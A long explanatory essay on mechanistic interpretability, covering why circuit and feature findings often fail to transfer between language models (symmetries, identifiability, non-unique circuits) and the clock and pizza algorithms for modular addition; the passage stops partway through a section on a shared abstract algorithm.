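# Why interpretability findings often fail to carry over between AI models, and why internal patterns can be too fragmented to explain a decision

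## What researchers look for inside a model, and what it means for a finding to carry over

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its output by examining the network's internal computation. Developers design a large language model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) and its training, but they do not write the procedures that the trained model follows. Those procedures emerge as training adjusts the model's weights, a huge collection of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Interpretability researchers work backwards from the finished weights to those procedures. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: break the network into parts, propose a role for each part, and test whether the proposal is right.

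Researchers have to do this on particular models, and a finding from one model may not hold in another, even one of the same design. Researchers may also identify many meaningful parts in a model and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer.

### How a transformer produces the next word

The most capable language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for teaching interpretability methods to non-experts. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

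That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added.

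Attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks alternate in reading from the stream and adding to it. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel and mainly move information between positions. Each head assigns weights only to the current token and earlier ones, then brings a transformed version of what those positions hold to the current position. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies again to return to the stream's size. The numbers in the middle are the activations of the block's neurons, and a block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model selects one token, appends it to the text and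 runs again.

Layers communicate only by reading linearly from the residual stream and adding to it, so an engineer could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no fixed meaning, and coordinate 300 in one model has no natural counterpart in another. Neurons are better candidates for natural units because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but their numbering is still arbitrary.

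### Features, superposition and circuits

Researchers hope to find features in these vectors. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, usually as a direction, meaning a fixed combination of neurons or stream coordinates whose strength rises when the property is present. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that launched much of the current research, takes its main examples from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Some of the network's neurons respond to curved edges, each at its own orientation. Another neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron that responds to several different features like this is called polysemantic, and it makes the network's connections hard to interpret. If a neuron that responds to five features feeds another that responds to five, the single connection between them covers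 25 possible links between features.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the standard example, a tiny network that stores five features in two dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

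Because the five features' directions are not all perpendicular, the features interfere with one another. Suppose one feature is present at strength 1. A measurement along its own direction gives 1, along the two neighbouring directions 0.31, and along the two far ones −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 and discarding anything below zero recovers the right feature, at a reduced strength of 0.69. Now suppose two features that are not neighbours are present together, each at strength 1. Measurements along their own directions give only 0.19, which falls below the threshold, while the direction between them gives 0.62. The readout therefore misses both real features and registers one that is absent. Superposition works only if such collisions are rare, which requires the features to be sparse, so that few are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats a feature stored this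 way as useful to the extent that its value can still be recovered despite the interference.

If features overlap like this, single neurons will not show them cleanly, so researchers need another way to separate them. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, and training favours accurate rebuilding with few active features. Researchers then name each feature by looking at which texts activate it. The rebuilding is inexact, and Sharkey and colleagues list this error among several known weaknesses of the method.

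A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. They can describe a circuit in terms of whole components (heads and MLP blocks), neurons, or learned features. This choice greatly affects how many parts they have to consider. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 234 components in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, whereas an SAE can have millions of features.

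### Ablation and patching on one prompt

To find out which parts belong in a circuit, researchers interfere with the model while it runs. Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which a competent model completes with "Rome". Ablation removes one part's contribution by overwriting its output with zeros, or with its average over many texts. If the model no longer answers "Rome", the part mattered, but there could be many reasons why. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that the activations also encode that the sentence is in English and that it states a fact about a location, and damaging any of this information can make the answer wrong.

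Activation patching narrows down what a model's activations represent by copying them from one prompt to another that differs in one respect. In the demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, the user runs the model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and saves the internal state at the token "Tower" in layer 20. The user then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites a state at the same layer with the saved one. The output changes from "Rome" to "Paris". Both prompts have the same language and grammar, so the copied state must hold something that distinguishes the two landmarks. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would instead help locate the parts of the model that select which fact about the Colosseum to recall.

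The direction of the transplant also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where one neuron responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". If a researcher takes the normal run and swaps in activations from random words at the head, the neuron or either word, the answer breaks, so all four are necessary. If the researcher instead puts normal activations into a run on random words, only the neuron restores the answer, because only the neuron combines information from both words. Two careful teams could therefore list different parts for the same mechanism if they patch in opposite directions. A successful patch also doesn't prove anything about prompts unlike the ones tested, or show that the circuit is the smallest one that would produce the answer.

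### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* is a well-known early statement of the hope that such findings hold in other models. In it, Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made three claims that they called speculative: features are the fundamental units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The third claim is the universality hypothesis.

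"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" reports curve detectors, and detectors for the boundary between fine and coarse patterns, in several image networks, but calls this evidence anecdotal. It also raises an objection to earlier work on whether networks learn the same features, because two neurons in different networks can be highly correlated without representing the same feature. For example, a detector of fur texture might be highly correlated with a detector of dogs' bodies. Low-level visual features might also be unusual in recurring across networks.

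The essay argued that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look up the contents of each new model. If it was mostly false, they would have to pick a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. The essay also allowed for cases in between, which *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls weak universality. In these cases, networks share a family of algorithms but differ in the particulars, whereas under strong universality they learn the same specific features and circuits. The question remains open, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists universality among the field's core hypotheses.

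### What could carry over

Saying that a finding "transfers" is ambiguous, because a finding has several parts, and some may hold in another model when others do not. Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* gives an imaginary example. A researcher studies Pythia-14m, a very small open model with six layers of four attention heads each, and concludes that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 track which modifiers belong to which noun.

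The exact location is the least likely thing to carry over. If someone retrained Pythia-14m from a different random start, there would be no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this job again, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. There would also be no reason to expect a feature to have the same exact direction in the residual stream, because the stream could be rotated without affecting behaviour.

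A looser claim is that some attention head in the new model, perhaps at a similar depth, also tracks noun phrases. From this, a researcher would know what kind of component to look for, but not where it is.

Researchers also look for the algorithm, the sequence of steps that the parts carry out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses the example of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One network might sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10, while another might check for duplicates by counting. Both can be right every time, but an explanation of the first would be false of the second. Two models can also carry out the same steps with different components.

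Finally, the method for finding a part may carry over when nothing else does. To find heads that attend to the preceding token, Trott measures how much attention each token gives to the one before it, averages this over a sentence, and compares the heads. Anyone can repeat this on a new model. A method is probably the most portable kind of result, but it saves the least work because researchers have to investigate each new model separately.

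### When two circuits count as the same

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, generalises these ambiguities by asking in what ways two circuits can be the same. He defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Interpretability researchers examine one or a few instances, but usually want to draw conclusions about a larger, unspecified population. Trott compares this with neuroscience, where no two brains are identical but researchers still generalise about types of cell by comparing their function, connections and development. He proposes five axes along which circuits might correspond, which apply to the noun-phrase heads roughly as follows.

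| Axis | What the circuits have in common | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Removing the heads harms the handling of noun phrases in both models |
| Developmental | When they appear in training | The heads form after a similar amount of text |
| Positional | Their layer, in absolute terms or as a share of total depth | The heads lie about halfway through both models |
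| Relational | Their links to other parts | In both models the heads connect to heads that attend to the previous token |
| Configurational | Their geometry | The heads' weights occupy a similar region of weight-space |

Trott treats function as the minimal standard and probably the only strictly necessary axis. He answers the objection that function is also sufficient by arguing that agreement on the other axes should raise confidence that two circuits really are alike, and that disagreement is informative too. He tried the scheme on the timing and position of previous-token heads in Pythia models trained from different seeds. He also considers the objection that automated tools will soon find circuits afresh in each new model, leaving little need to generalise. He replies that researchers would then have a mass of separate findings and would still need a vocabulary for describing how models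 resemble each other.

In the permutation task, one network sorts and the other counts, but both do the same job. This suggests that function alone is too weak a test for some purposes. Sun and Toneva propose a stricter test, under which two interpretations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. They estimate this by altering parts of each model outside its circuit to create variants, then checking whether the two sets of variants can be told apart by their internal representations. The procedure does not require writing down the algorithm first, but it depends on correctly identifying which parts are irrelevant.

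Any claim that models share something also needs to state how the models differ. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) lists many possible differences. Researchers can change only the seed, which is the random starting point of training, or they can change the model's size, training data or architecture. They can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further, often on a narrower set of examples. Gurnee and colleagues assume that a new seed is the smallest of these changes, so that similarity across seeds gives a rough bound on how much similarity to expect after larger ones. Fine-tuning arguably does not belong on that scale. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and inherits its numbering and directions, so even an exact location has some chance of surviving, which it would not have in a model trained from scratch.

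### Naming parts and explaining an answer

Even if every feature and head in one model had a counterpart in the next, those parts might not explain what either model does. Sharkey and colleagues hold that understanding a network's mechanisms should allow a researcher to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. A list of feature names does not meet that standard. For the Colosseum prompt, an SAE might show active features for ancient monuments, Italy, cities and statements of location. These are plausible, but they don't show which feature made "Rome" more likely than "Milan", which heads it acted through, or what would happen if the prompt asked for the country instead. This is because an SAE breaks down the activations that pass between a network's mechanisms but does not describe the mechanisms.

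A list of meaningful parts can fail to explain an output because it has too many parts. Sun and Toneva warn that for a task as general as predicting the next word, the search for a circuit may mark the entire model as important, leaving a circuit no simpler than the model. The parts can also be too broad. A head that matters for almost every task will appear in the circuits for both "Rome" and "Prize", so finding it there explains little about either. Or the parts may cover too little of the computation. Some researchers who build circuits from SAE features add "error nodes" for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Sharkey and colleagues say these nodes contain "everything else". If much of the computation that produces "Rome" passes through an error node, the named features account for only part of the cause.

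Explaining how a model does a task is also different from explaining one answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracts a separate circuit for each input by ranking the model's parts by estimated effect and keeping a fixed percentage from the top. The task's circuit then consists of the parts that appear in at least a chosen share of those individual circuits. A share close to 100 percent excludes parts specific to the Colosseum, while a low share includes many parts that many of the individual answers hardly used. Olah and colleagues acknowledged early on that claims about circuits are much narrower than claims about a model's overall behaviour, and hoped that enough effort would connect the two.

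Making an explanation more precise can also make it less general. The loose claim that "a head in the middle layers brings the landmark's location forward" has a fair chance of being true of many models. A description precise enough to predict when a particular model will answer "Rome" has to include specific heads, directions and strengths, which are the details least likely to recur in other models.

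## Theory: why models that behave alike can differ inside

Two networks can give the same output on every input and still have completely different numbers inside. The difference may be only in notation, as when two networks contain the same neurons in a different order, or the networks may take different steps to reach the same answer. Several mathematical results address how similar networks that behave alike must be inside. Most give reasons to expect mismatches, but one gives a reason to expect a close match, though only at the very end of the network.

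### Reordered neurons and rotated streams

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives the simplest example. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the weights but not the function, because the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. Even a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, and the task does not favour any of them.

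Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, cites a 1992 proof by Sussmann about networks with one hidden layer, tanh activations and no redundant neurons. If two such networks compute the same function, their weights can differ only in the order and signs of the neurons. The signs can differ because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so negating a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output.

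The residual stream can vary much more without changing a model's outputs. Suppose a tiny model has a two-dimensional stream, and an early layer writes a feature along the direction (1, 0). When the feature has strength 3, the stream holds (3, 0). A later layer reads the feature by taking the dot product with (1, 0) and gets 3. If we rotate everything by 90 degrees anticlockwise, the early layer writes along (0, 1), the stream holds (0, 3), and the later layer, now reading along (0, 1), still gets 3. The two models have identical outputs, but the feature's directions in them have a cosine similarity of 0, as if they were unrelated.

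A researcher who copied (1, 0) from the first model and used it to look for the feature in the second would not find it. Steering the second model with this vector, which means adding it to the stream to change the model's behaviour, could affect the wrong feature. Suppose the first model has another feature along (0, 1). The rotation moves that feature to (−1, 0), so adding (1, 0) to the second model's stream would suppress it and leave the intended feature unchanged.

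*ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods for large models, notes that the same holds in any number of dimensions. In a large stream, a typical rotation leaves a direction nearly perpendicular to the original. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, for example, usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. A similarity near zero between directions from two separately trained models is therefore no evidence that the models represent different things.

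### What nonlinear functions and normalisation rule out

This freedom does not extend to neurons, because rotating their inputs can change what the next layer receives. If two neurons receive 1 and −1 and apply ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, they output (1, 0). If an engineer first rotates the inputs by 90 degrees to (1, 1), applies ReLU and then rotates the result back, the next layer receives (1, −1) instead.

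How much a model's internals can vary without changing its output depends on the function each part computes. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) sort the parts of a transformer by which changes leave its output the same. For neurons in an MLP block that uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, reordering is the only such change they find. With ReLU, an engineer can also split one neuron into two that together have the same effect, so a neuron in a narrow network might correspond to several in a wider one. Attention heads can also be reordered. Inside a head, the query and key matrices, which set how much attention each token receives, affect the output only through their product, so an engineer can transform one and undo the change in the other.

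Normalisation limits which rotations of the residual stream leave a model's behaviour unchanged. A transformer rescales the stream before each layer uses it. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides by their spread and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the vector's overall size before applying the gains. Dividing by overall size is compatible with any rotation, since rotations preserve a vector's length. The subtraction and the gains depend on the particular coordinates, so not every rotation is compatible with them.

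Sweeney works out which changes to the residual stream's coordinates leave a model's outputs the same. With LayerNorm, the coordinates can be reordered or all their signs flipped together. With RMSNorm, they can be reordered and each sign flipped independently, as long as the gains distinguish the coordinates. In tests on seven architectures, these permitted changes altered the models' output scores by little more than 0.0001, which is rounding error. Flipping individual signs in GPT-2, which LayerNorm doesn't permit, altered them by about 106.

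The signs matter in practice. Sweeney trained a small set of extra weights that let Qwen2.5-1.5B classify the sentiment of film reviews, then moved them to a copy of the model with reordered and sign-flipped coordinates. Accuracy was 94.4 percent when the transfer corrected for both changes. When it corrected only for the reordering, accuracy fell to 52.3 percent, no better than without the extra weights.

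Multiplying the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices makes full rotation possible again. Theus and colleagues treat LayerNorm's mean subtraction the same way, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies the technique to much larger models. None of this changes what the model computes. The gains limit how an engineer can store a model, but they give little reason to expect a feature to lie along a particular coordinate.

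Researchers therefore compare neurons and residual streams in different ways. A neuron still computes the same thing when its position changes, so they can look for the single neuron in the other model that matches it best. Directions in the residual stream have no such match, so researchers have to fit a map that translates one stream into the other, either by running both models on the same texts or by comparing their weights.

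Theus and colleagues aligned two separately trained GPT-2 models by fitting one rotation for the whole residual stream and reordering the neurons in each layer. They could then move in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's with little or no rise in error. This suggests that much of the apparent difference between the models came from their coordinates and neuron order, although low error does not show that their circuits match.

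Sweeney matched the stream's coordinates one-to-one between models, without a rotation. For models from separate training runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, the matching failed on new text, and only 0.5 to 3.1 percent of coordinates had stable partners. Models fine-tuned from the same parent kept 96.2 to 100 percent of their coordinates in place.

### Many explanations of one tiny network

Symmetries produce copies of a network that differ only in how the same computation is written, and a good enough map between the copies can undo the difference. A harder problem can arise within a single network with fixed weights, where several incompatible explanations may all pass researchers' tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable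 in this sense.

The study used networks small enough to check every possible circuit. The main example is a network that computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. A network might combine "at least one" with "not both", or it might combine "the first but not the second" with "the second but not the first".

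In one search, Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits first. They deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections, ran what remained as a standalone network, and kept only the circuits that made no errors. They then tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate. A gate fit a neuron only if some threshold on the neuron's activation separated the gate's 0s from its 1s on every input. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

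The other search began with an algorithm and looked for the neurons that carried it out. Its test was interchange intervention accuracy, a systematic form of activation patching. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain neurons hold the value of "not both". The researcher patches their activations from one input into a run on another and makes the same substitution in the algorithm. The score is the share of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm then give the same answer. Using only two candidate algorithms, Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways of assigning steps to neurons that scored perfectly, and both algorithms had at least one. (They counted only minimal assignments, to avoid listing variants of the same one.)

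These totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. For a similar network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and the first two differ only in the function they assign to the output neuron. If P and Q are the neurons that feed it, the function is "not P" in one interpretation and "Q and not P" in the other. These give different answers only when P and Q are both off, which never happens on the inputs tested, so a researcher could reasonably call them one explanation with a detail left open. The rival algorithms in the second search are harder to count as one explanation, because they involve different intermediate steps and still pass a causal test on every pair of inputs.

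As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the other. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one minimal assignment of steps to neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the researchers considered only circuits that left out more than 30 percent of the network.

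All this concerns toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are drastically different. They also trained one larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also reports interchangeable circuits in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### When an explanation becomes unique

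Sun and Toneva point out that a valid circuit can't be unique without some rule for choosing among circuits, because adding an idle part or changing the coordinates of an intermediate step produces another valid circuit. An obvious rule is to prefer the smallest circuit, but finding it is computationally intractable in general.

More than one smallest circuit may also explain the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a network with two parallel pathways. Its two minimal explanations mirror each other exactly, so neither is simpler. In this example, intervening on single components does leave only one explanation. The paper calls the problem overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce the same behaviour. It distinguishes this from underspecification, in which the evidence fits many models because the researcher has allowed too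 many kinds of explanation. Preferring simpler explanations helps mainly with underspecification, while overdetermination calls for more varied interventions.

On this view, whether an explanation is unique depends on the interpretability task as well as the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines a task by three choices: which questions an explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, not counting variants that differ only by symmetries the researcher has agreed to ignore. If some explanation answers every question perfectly, dropping questions can add equally good explanations but never rule any out. Asking only whether a circuit reproduces the model's output is an undemanding test, so it is unsurprising that many circuits pass it.

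The number of explanations also depends on what the network has learned. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network of fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each added gate, up to about four gates. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on similar toy networks, reports that simpler tasks leave more redundant circuits and that wider hidden layers have many more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness. A plausible reading is that spare capacity creates rival explanations. It is unclear what this implies for large language models, which must perform a vast number of tasks but also have very wide layers.

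Some researchers would not mind having several explanations. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If the goal is to predict or control a model, any explanation that does so may be good enough. But a researcher who claims to have found the algorithm a network actually uses needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

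If a network has dozens of valid circuits, a search could find different circuits in two identical models. A mismatch between circuits is therefore weak evidence that the models differ until researchers know how much the search's results vary on a single model.

### When identical outputs do force a match

Roeder and colleagues proved a theorem that points the other way. It covers any model that gives a token y, following an input x, the probability

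p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over every possible token y′. Here f(x) is the vector of M numbers that the network produces just before its last matrix, and g(y) is the vector that this matrix holds for the token y. Their dot product is the token's score. GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers have this form.

The theorem makes two main assumptions about a pair of such models with the same M. They must assign exactly the same probabilities on every input. Their token vectors must also be diverse enough that one can choose M pairs of tokens whose differences g(a) − g(b) point in M independent directions in each model. This takes at least M + 1 tokens, which language models easily have. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens, and its final vector has 768 dimensions. Under these assumptions, there is an invertible matrix A such that f′(x)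 = A f(x) for every input, where f′ belongs to the second model.

The proof is short. Suppose both models complete the Colosseum prompt with "Rome" with probability 0.8 and with "Milan" with probability 0.1. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum in the formula, and taking the logarithm leaves

f(x)·(g(Rome) − g(Milan)) = ln 8 ≈ 2.08.

The second model has the same probabilities, so its vectors must also give 2.08. Each pair of tokens therefore provides a measurement of the final vector that is the same in both models, and M independent measurements completely determine a vector of M numbers. Let the columns of L be the M differences from the first model, and the columns of L′ be those from the second. Then L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x), so f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x). The matrix (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ depends only on the tokens, so the same map works for every prompt.

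This is a strong guarantee. Researchers often use simple classifiers called probes to read a property from a model's activations, and any linear probe on one model's final vector would have an exact counterpart in the other. But A can stretch and shear as well as rotate, so two features at right angles in one model could be almost parallel in the other, with the token vectors changing to compensate.

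Roeder and colleagues also tested how closely trained networks approach this ideal. In small image models, separately trained networks came closer to a linear match with more data or hidden units. The researchers then ran four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last hidden layer was much more strongly correlated across the models than the three earlier layers they examined. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because the four models differ in width and do not produce identical probabilities, but the pattern is what one would expect from it.

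The weaker match in earlier layers matters because most circuits are there. The theorem treats everything before the last matrix as a single function and does not constrain how the network computes it. Two networks could therefore have perfectly matching final vectors even if one sorts a list and the other counts duplicates.

### When outputs are only nearly identical

No two separately trained language models give exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that even models with nearly identical outputs need not have nearly matching final vectors. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities, weighting each outcome by its probability under the first model.

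The proof starts with a model that has a clear favourite label for each input. It builds a second model by rearranging the label vectors so that former neighbours lie far apart, and moving each input's vector along with its favourite label. For a suitable rearrangement, no linear map turns one model's input vectors into the other's. The proof then lengthens all the label vectors in both models, which leaves the input vectors unchanged but pushes each model's probability towards its favourite label. Because the two models have the same favourites, the KL divergence between them shrinks towards zero. In a simulation, as the length grew from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The average correlation between the two representations, after fitting the best linear maps, never rose above 0.001, where 1 would be a perfect match.

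This is consistent with the earlier theorem, because KL divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely tokens, while the theorem requires the models to agree on them too. Suppose two models both give "Rome" a probability of 0.999, but one makes "Milan" a thousand times likelier than "banana" and the other does the reverse. This disagreement barely changes the divergence, but the proof requires the ratio of "Milan" to "banana" to be the same in both models, just as it does for the ratio of "Rome" to "Milan".

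Something similar can happen in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final vectors from different random starts. In one network the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the correlation between their representations was only 0.55. The example shows that equal performance does not imply similar representations, but it is weaker than the proof because the networks' outputs were not close (the KL divergence was about 1.1) and two dimensions leave very little room for arranging ten classes.

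Nielsen and colleagues also offer a partial fix, a different distance between output distributions that accounts for how the log-probability of every label varies, including unlikely ones. If two models are within ε of each other on this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions and a dissimilarity of 1 means no match at all. With 768 dimensions, this guarantees nothing unless ε is below about 0.00065. Even their two-dimensional image classifiers were not close enough for the bound to be informative.

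### What the proofs leave to experiment

These results show that models that behave alike can differ inside, but they provide little evidence about how often training produces such models. Training may almost never produce a rearranged model like those built for the proofs. In experiments on artificial data, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks had more similar representations. They also note that learned representations often seem robust to changes in data and architecture. The Platonic representation hypothesis is the conjecture that models converge on a shared representation as they become more capable. Because it concerns what training tends to produce, only measurements on trained models can test it.

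In the toy experiments, wider networks had final representations that were more alike across training runs, but each network also contained many more valid circuits. Researchers therefore have to measure representations and circuits separately. The linear theorem has no counterpart for the middle layers of a transformer, where interpretability researchers do much of their work. Nielsen and colleagues describe this as an open problem.

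Two models can seem more similar than they are if the map used to compare them is too flexible. A general linear map between two streams of 4,096 dimensions has nearly 17 million adjustable numbers. It can fit up to 4,096 linearly independent activation vectors perfectly, even if the models have nothing in common. A good fit is evidence of similarity only on texts that were not used to fit the map, and it should preferably be compared with the fit to an untrained network.

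## Retraining experiments: the same network trained from different random starts

The most direct way to measure how much training varies is to train the same network several times, changing only the random seed, and compare the results. This is easiest with small networks that learn a mathematical task, because researchers can work out the whole algorithm one network uses and check whether the others use it too. With language models, they have to compare individual parts, such as neurons and attention heads, without knowing the full computation those parts belong to.

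### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock face, where 5 + 9 = 2. Researchers had already found that a small transformer trained on this task solves it by adding angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that similar networks often solve it another way. Their networks added numbers modulo 59, but both methods are easier to follow modulo 12.

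Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle, so that 5 sits at 150 degrees and 9 at 270 degrees. The clock algorithm adds the angles. The total is 420 degrees, or 60 degrees after removing a full turn, and the number at 60 degrees is 2. A network stores each point as the cosine and sine of its angle, and adding angles in this form requires multiplication: cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Attention makes this multiplication possible because a head multiplies the information it moves by weights that also depend on the input.

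The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. The midpoint of 5 and 9 lies at 210 degrees and the midpoint of 0 and 2 at 30 degrees, so both are on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on this line, and every other answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are the same whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

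The method breaks down when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 4 + 10 = 2 and 5 + 11 = 4, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish the two sums. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks use several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8 percent of sums right, compared with 91.4 percent with three circles.

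The two algorithms also score the possible answers differently. On a circle where each number t sits at angle wt, the clock gives the answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The pizza multiplies that score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Modulo 12, the clock gives the correct answers to 5 + 9 and 4 + 10 a score of 1, while the pizza gives them 0.5 and 0. In the network that Zhong and colleagues identified as a pizza, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the scores from each isolated circle. The clock formula still explained about 75 percent, so a researcher who had tried only that formula might have taken the fit as rough confirmation that the network used the clock.

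To find what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues varied how much the networks could use attention, from fixed and equal attention on every token to normal attention. Networks with little attention learned the pizza algorithm and those with more learned the clock algorithm, and the switch between them was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the clock. They suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. Some networks near the boundary may use the clock algorithm on one circle and the pizza algorithm on another.

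Most of the networks did not have such neat circles. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test of circularity, and only 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for later work. The clock and the pizza are therefore the best understood solutions, and it is unclear how many others exist.

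### One algorithm or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a modular sum into smaller ones. For example, because 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 share no factors, any number from 0 to 11 can be identified by its remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4. To add 5 and 9 modulo 12, we can add their remainders modulo 3 (2 + 0 = 2) and modulo 4 (1 + 1 = 2). The answer is 2, the only number from 0 to 11 that has remainder 2 in both cases.

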